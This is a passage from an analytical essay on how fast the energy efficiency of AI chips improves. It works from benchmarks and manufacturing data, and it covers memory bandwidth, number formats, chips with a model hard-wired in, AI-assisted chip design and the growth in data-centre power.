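Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, provide a check on the earlier step, from the A100 to the H100. In Dally's 2023 slides, the H100 trained networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results two and a half years earlier. Better software had meanwhile made the A100 itself up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximums come from the same test, the new hardware made training about 2.7 times as fast. The H100's rated power is 1.75 times the A100's, so it did about 1.5 times as much work per joule, barely more than the 1.4 times that TSMC's figures give for manufacturing alone. The H100 could also use 8-bit floating point, which the A100 lacked.

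Faster memory can save energy without a change to the arithmetic. The H100 and H200 use the same generation of processor die, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that the H200 used 16–39% less energy per token on three small language models. The two cards also differ in form and power settings, so memory may not explain the whole saving. The typical power reading on the H100 was 313 watts, less than half its rating, which is consistent with a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data.

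A chip with a higher peak speed isn't always faster in practice. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared Nvidia's B200 with the B300, which Nvidia markets as Blackwell Ultra. On a language model with 70 billion weights, the B300's throughput was 24–27% lower. It was up to 5.6 times slower at running image networks and 16 times slower on a physics program that needs 64-bit numbers. While running the image networks, it drew only 36–53% of its rated power, so much of the chip was idle. The B300 was faster on one large vision model, where both chips ran close to full power.

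Software may account for some of these results. Zand and colleagues found that two B300 systems with identical chips differed by a factor of 2.1 in how quickly they began to answer, only because one of them ran a development version of the serving software. Nvidia reports in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that software raised performance per watt on one new model, DeepSeek V4, up to fivefold in a month. A specialization return measured soon after a chip's launch, before such gains, can therefore be far too low.

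### Returns at constant precision

The table below divides each gain in 8-bit operations per joule by the gain from manufacturing. The manufacturing gains are based on TSMC's stated power savings, with the refinement from 5 to 4 nm counted as a gain of 1.1 to 1.2 times.

| Step | Gain at 8 bits | From manufacturing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| H100 to B200 | 1.6 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
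| B200 to Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.8 |

The return for AI chips grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.1 over the six years, or 15–20% a year, compared with 4–5% a year for Bitcoin miners after 2016. AI chips have clearly not reached a plateau by the definition used for the other chips.

The figure is probably too high, because it is based on peak speeds and rated power. Measured results give returns of about 1.1 for the first step and 1.1 to 1.2 for the second, which would be only a few percent a year. Rubin is too new for a similar check, and its power rating is a commercial choice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes an increase from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to compete with AMD's chips. At the higher rating, Rubin's return is at the bottom of its range.

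The choice of number format matters as much. At 16 bits, the return over the same six years is only 1.0 to 1.4, and all of the gain came before Rubin. The return appears to be leveling off for buyers who need 16-bit arithmetic, but not for those who can use 8 bits.

For text generation, bytes read per joule are a better guide than operations per joule. Bytes read per joule roughly doubled between the A100 and Rubin, a gain of 11–13% a year, while 8-bit operations per joule rose by 30–36% a year. Nvidia claims that a Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. But Rubin's arithmetic is only about twice as efficient as the B200's, and its memory only 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient. If the claim holds up, most of the gain must come from the links between chips, from software, and from choosing a model and response speed that suit the new rack.

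Nvidia has also turned to a different kind of memory. In December 2025 it spent $20 billion to bring in the staff and technology of Groq. Groq's chips hold about 500 megabytes of data beside the arithmetic circuits, according to Hashrate Index. Reading data from there takes less energy than reading it from external memory, but at one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would fill 140 such chips.

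Better design therefore still improves AI chips at constant precision, but only by about 10–20% per generation in the measured comparisons, much less than Nvidia gained from lower-precision numbers and more silicon.

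## What the three histories predict for AI chips

Mining, video decoding and graphics all improved enormously when they moved onto specialized hardware, and after that they improved mostly at the same rate as transistors. AI chips have improved faster than manufacturing by using fewer bits per number, spending less energy on instructions and reusing each value more often after fetching it from memory. If AI follows the other three, its gains in work per joule will slow to the rate of manufacturing improvements once designers have exhausted these techniques.

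### The slowdown in numbers

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has risen about 40% a year, doubling about every two years. TSMC's stated power savings between 5 nm in 2020 and 2 nm in 2025 equal an efficiency gain of 14–17% a year, or about 15%. Dividing 1.40 by 1.15 gives 1.22, so number formats and design have together added about 22% a year.

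At a yearly gain of g, the number of years efficiency takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 40% a year this is 2.1 years. Without the 22%, it is 5.0 years.

| Assumption | Gain per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 40% | 2.1 years | 29× |
| Process at 15%, design at 5% | 21% | 3.7 years | 6.6× |
| Process alone at 15% | 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0× |
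| Process alone at 10% | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6× |
| Process stops, design at 5% | 5% | 14 years | 1.6× |

The 5% for design is the upper end of what Bitcoin miners gained after 2016. The 10% row is plausible because AI chips spend much of their energy moving data, and newer processes save less energy on that than on arithmetic. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) cites published figures for the change from 45 to 7 nm. The energy used for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, but the energy used to read a small on-chip memory fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4. The energy needed to drive a signal along a wire fell less than twofold, and the energy needed to reach external memory over a conventional interface didn't fall at all.

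Efficiency gains at 16 bits may already have started to slow. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, the number of 16-bit operations Nvidia's chips perform per joule rose by only 5–12% a year, though this may partly reflect Nvidia's preference for narrower formats. Designers can halve a 4-bit format only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1.

### How close the arithmetic is to its floor

Matrix multiplication is stable and highly parallel, two of the properties that made mining run out of design gains. It accounts for most of the work done by both Google's TPU of 2015 and Nvidia's chip of 2026. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) attributes the TPU's success to this stability, because Google built the chip for matrix arithmetic in general rather than for one model.

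Current AI chips also have little instruction overhead left to remove. Work by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose start-up Exstill designs AI chips, can be used to estimate how much the arithmetic itself could improve. They laid out a circuit for 8-bit floating-point multiplication on a 5 nm-class process and simulated every switching gate. Each multiply-add took 246 femtojoules. Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations, so this is equivalent to 8.1 trillion operations per joule.

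Nvidia's B200, made on a refined 5 nm process, performs 4.5 trillion operations per joule at its rated power. Eliminating the energy used by everything except the multiply-adds would make it only 1.8 times as efficient. Rubin, at 7.6 to 9.7 trillion, is also close to the 11 or 12 trillion that the same multiply-add circuit might reach at 3 nm. A lower voltage or a better circuit could exceed these limits, but the comparison with miners looks sound for training and reading prompts, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

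### Room outside the arithmetic

Writing text, by contrast, can take far more energy than the arithmetic requires. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured an Nvidia B300 running Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with 16,000 tokens of earlier text. Each new token requires 3.6 billion multiply-adds, which take at least 0.89 millijoules at 246 femtojoules each. The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen, or 1,120 and 391 times that minimum.

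For one user, reading from memory took about a quarter of the time. Most of the rest was a fixed delay that Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute to layers of software and to launching many small operations. With sixteen users, reading each user's stored conversation took most of the time.

Exstill is selling an alternative to Nvidia's B300, and the test favors Exstill's product because the B300 is built to run large models for many users and the serving software was untuned. Exstill estimates that tuning would cut the ratios by about half, which would still leave a gap of roughly 200 to 560 times. Mining chips have no comparable room for improvement, because they hardly use memory.

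Other companies are working on this gap too. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's first chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open models. OpenAI attributes the gain to how it places data and connects the chips. But it doesn't name the manufacturing process, and a move from 4 to 3 nm would alone increase work per watt by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory but didn't run the full suite.

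AI models also change, as video standards do. New models can give chip designers new work, but the history of video decoders gives little reason to expect larger gains from it. Change is also a risk for narrowly specialized chips. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* points out that software improvements, such as compressing stored conversations, can lower the cost of a token without new hardware and may shrink the task a chip was built to speed up.

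AI chips differ from Bitcoin miners most in that designers can change the model to suit the chip. The Bitcoin network rejects any hash that isn't exact SHA-256, but a language model only has to give good answers. In Exstill's simulations, a chip designed for the unchanged Qwen model used 3.0 millijoules per token. When the search could also change the model, holding its accuracy at predicting text constant, energy fell to 0.52 millijoules per token, less than the original model's arithmetic alone would use. Nobody has manufactured either chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count such a gain as a specialization return.

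*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) goes further and argues that architecture now contributes more than manufacturing. It cites a finding that moving from 12 to 3 nm speeds up transformers, the type of model behind nearly all large language models, by at most 2.9 times. Specialized designs at 12 nm can beat general-purpose ones at 7 nm by 2.5 times when running models, with 7 times the power efficiency. But this second comparison measures a platform change, from general-purpose chips to specialized ones. It doesn't show how much the next specialized chip can add, unless AI has another platform change to come.

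### Chips with a model built in

GPUs and TPUs can run almost any neural network. A designer can give up some of that flexibility by building a model's architecture (the sequence of calculations it performs) into the chip, and can build in the weights as well.

The start-up Etched originally promised a chip, Sohu, that would run only transformers. It said a server with eight of them would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and replace 160 H100s. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) instead describes systems for leading models in general and doesn't mention transformers, although Converge Digest (2026) still classifies the company's chips as transformer-specific.

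Etched now emphasizes voltage, saying its arithmetic circuits run at under half the usual level. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so this would cut it to less than a quarter. Bitcoin miners made the same one-time saving. Etched had released no third-party benchmarks at its June launch, according to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments*. Etched (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street received the first rack in July and called its early results pleasing.

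Exstill's design fixes the architecture but lets the owner load new weights, so a new task requires training but not a new chip. Taalas, another start-up, fixes both the architecture and the weights. Its HC1 chip contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

Taalas lists 53 billion transistors for the HC1, fewer than seven per weight. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so just storing a 3-bit weight would take 18. Hard-wiring the weights can therefore save chip area and the energy used to fetch them.

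Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, explain how a larger model might fit. They simulated a design, the HNLPU, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose 4-bit weights can take only 16 values. To compute one output, a conventional chip multiplies each of 2,880 inputs by its weight. In the HNLPU, metal wires carry all the inputs that share a weight to the same region, which adds them up and multiplies the sum once:

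a·x₁ + a·x₂ + … = a·(x₁ + x₂ + …)

Sixteen multiplications then replace 2,880. The weights exist only as the pattern of the wires.

| Design | Fixed | Weights | Silicon | Speed | Energy per token | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exstill | architecture | 1.7 billion | 526 mm², 5 nm class | 19,921 tokens/s for each of 12 users | 0.52 mJ | simulated |
| Taalas HC1 | architecture and weights | 8 billion | 815 mm², 6 nm | about 17,000 tokens/s for one user | not published | working chip |
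| HNLPU | architecture and weights | 120 billion | 13,232 mm² on 16 chips, 5 nm | 249,960 tokens/s in total | 28 mJ | simulated |

Taalas measured its chip's speed at close to 17,000 tokens a second (CNX Software, 2026), and the company's figure for a B200 GPU is 353 (Werner, 2026, *Taalas HC1*). A GPU can serve many users at once, so the 48-fold gap in speed per user overstates the gap in total output.

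The HNLPU's claimed advantage needs a similar correction. Liu and colleagues claim 1,047 times the energy efficiency of an H100, but their throughput ratio implies that the H100 generated only 45 tokens a second. On the same model, OpenAI reports about 45 tokens per joule for the GB200, counting prompt tokens, which outnumber output tokens by about eight to one. Dividing by nine leaves 5 output tokens per joule for the GB200, or 9.5 for Jalapeño, compared with 36 for the HNLPU. That reduces the HNLPU's advantage to a factor of 4 to 7, which is a rough estimate because the tests differ in other ways. Miners gained a similar factor of 6 when they moved from FPGAs to ASICs.

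### The cost of a model that can't change

A Bitcoin ASIC lost its value only when a better ASIC arrived. A chip built to run one fixed AI model can also become obsolete when someone releases a better model, even if it is still the best chip for running the old model.

Putting a new model into silicon therefore has to be cheap. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers change between models, and that Taalas needs about two months for a new design. The HNLPU would cost an estimated $184 million at first and $44.3 million for each new set of weights. Liu and colleagues calculate that it would deliver 8.6 times as much throughput per dollar as H100s with yearly updates, and 12.7 times as much with none. Quarterly updates would cost $177 million a year.

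Model size is another obstacle. Taalas's chips hold 8 billion weights each, so a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 of them, each close to the maximum die size. The same model would still need about 50 of the company's second-generation chips, which are aimed at models of about 20 billion weights. Chips made on older processes are cheaper but hold fewer weights. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that a 28 nm chip of 520 mm² could hold a model of 1.1 billion weights.

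Accuracy can suffer too. Bajic, who runs Taalas, acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that compressing Llama's weights to 3 and 6 bits lowered the model's quality and that it isn't a leading model. Bajic plans to use a standard 4-bit format next.

These drawbacks matter least for small models whose task stays the same, such as screening messages or drafting text for a larger model to check. Another platform change looks likely for such work. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and intends to run Taalas's chips alongside GPUs, which fits this split between small and large models. Hard-wiring the largest models is much riskier while developers keep replacing them.

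Models could also be changed more radically to suit the hardware. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes transformer-like models redesigned for chips whose circuits behave randomly at very low power. Extropic, which develops the chips, claims an energy-efficiency gain of more than 100 times over GPUs. That claim is about models built for its hardware, not existing models run on it unchanged.

### How long a lead lasts

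In their essay for SIGARCH, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call gains from optimization "non-recurring" and expect chips to hit the wall soon after transistor budgets stop growing. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth studied specialization as an economic choice in 2021. Andrews, in *The Decline of GPT’s and Feasibility of Specialization*, gives their estimates of how many chips a buyer needs before a specialized design pays off:

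| Yearly improvement of CPUs | Chip 100 times as fast | Chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, at the peak of Moore's law | 83,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
| 8%, from 2008 to 2013 | 15,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Treating specialization as a one-time gain explains the difference. A chip that starts out twice as fast as a CPU loses its lead in 1.8 years if CPUs improve by 48% a year, but keeps it for 9 years if they improve by 8%.

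The same reasoning applies to GPUs. If their efficiency gains fell from 40% to 15% a year, a chip twice as efficient would stay ahead for five years instead of two. A plateau in GPUs would therefore give companies more reason to build narrower chips, and might bring about the next platform change.

Many chip designers still expect progress to continue. OpenAI is already developing two successors to Jalapeño, and slides by the computer architect John Hennessy, hosted by Stanford University, list packaging and the links between chips among the next sources of improvement. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) agrees that better transistors are no longer enough and points to number formats, memory, software and the joint design of whole systems as sources of further gains. Fuchs and Wentzlaff recommended some of the same approaches. The disagreement is over how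 many years such gains can last, and none of these sources shows that they can recur indefinitely.

### AI-assisted chip design

AI could change that answer by making design work faster and cheaper. OpenAI says AI helped its team take Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, about half the typical time according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). AI also improved the chip's arithmetic circuits, though OpenAI doesn't say by how much. On the finished chip, AI-written programs for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

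Architect Labs reports an even shorter project, in which two engineers wrote a specification and the company's AI designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks. The design runs on an FPGA, so the company has yet to show how Redwood would perform as a manufactured chip.

Faster design does not necessarily mean larger total gains. Suppose better design could still improve a mature chip twofold. Human engineers who took eight years to find that improvement would add 9% a year, while AI that took two years would add 41% a year. With AI, the chip would reach the plateau six years sooner, and after that it would improve only as fast as the manufacturing process allowed, just as it would with human engineers.

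*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) gives a small example of a design search that relied on better manufacturing. A program trained by reinforcement learning chose AI chip designs for several manufacturing processes. For newer processes, it chose larger grids of processing units, up to 41 by 42 at 3 nm. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute most of the resulting speed to the transistors.

AI could also widen the search for better designs. Exstill's automated search for its data-centre chip compared 522,675 combinations of model and chip, and 313 of them offered the best available trade-offs between quality and a combined measure of energy and delay. Human teams could never evaluate so many by hand, and most earlier designers treated the model as fixed.

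Cheap design could also make specialization worthwhile for many more tasks. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI agents write separate programs for 189 families of Boolean satisfiability problems. The programs cost $37 each on average and ran about 5 times as fast as leading general-purpose programs, including the time to check their answers. Software costs nothing to manufacture, but a chip needs masks and enough buyers to pay for them, so AI can't lower the price of a specialized chip nearly as far.

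### More chips instead of better ones

Slower gains in chip efficiency wouldn't stop the growth of AI computing, because companies can build more chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power those chips draw must grow about 1.8-fold a year.

If efficiency gains dropped to 15% a year while electrical power kept growing at its current rate, new computing power would still grow about 2.05-fold a year, doubling every 12 months instead of every 9.

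Falling prices can also hide a slowdown in chip improvement. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, adjusted for the number of bits, has risen by 49% a year since 2023. It also notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin, so competition could keep lowering the cost of computing for a while after the chips themselves stopped improving quickly.

Electricity supply is harder to expand indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, and finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI expects current trends in computing to continue through 2030. Over ten years, though, if energy efficiency improved by 15% a year instead of 40%, the same amount of computing would take about seven times as much power.
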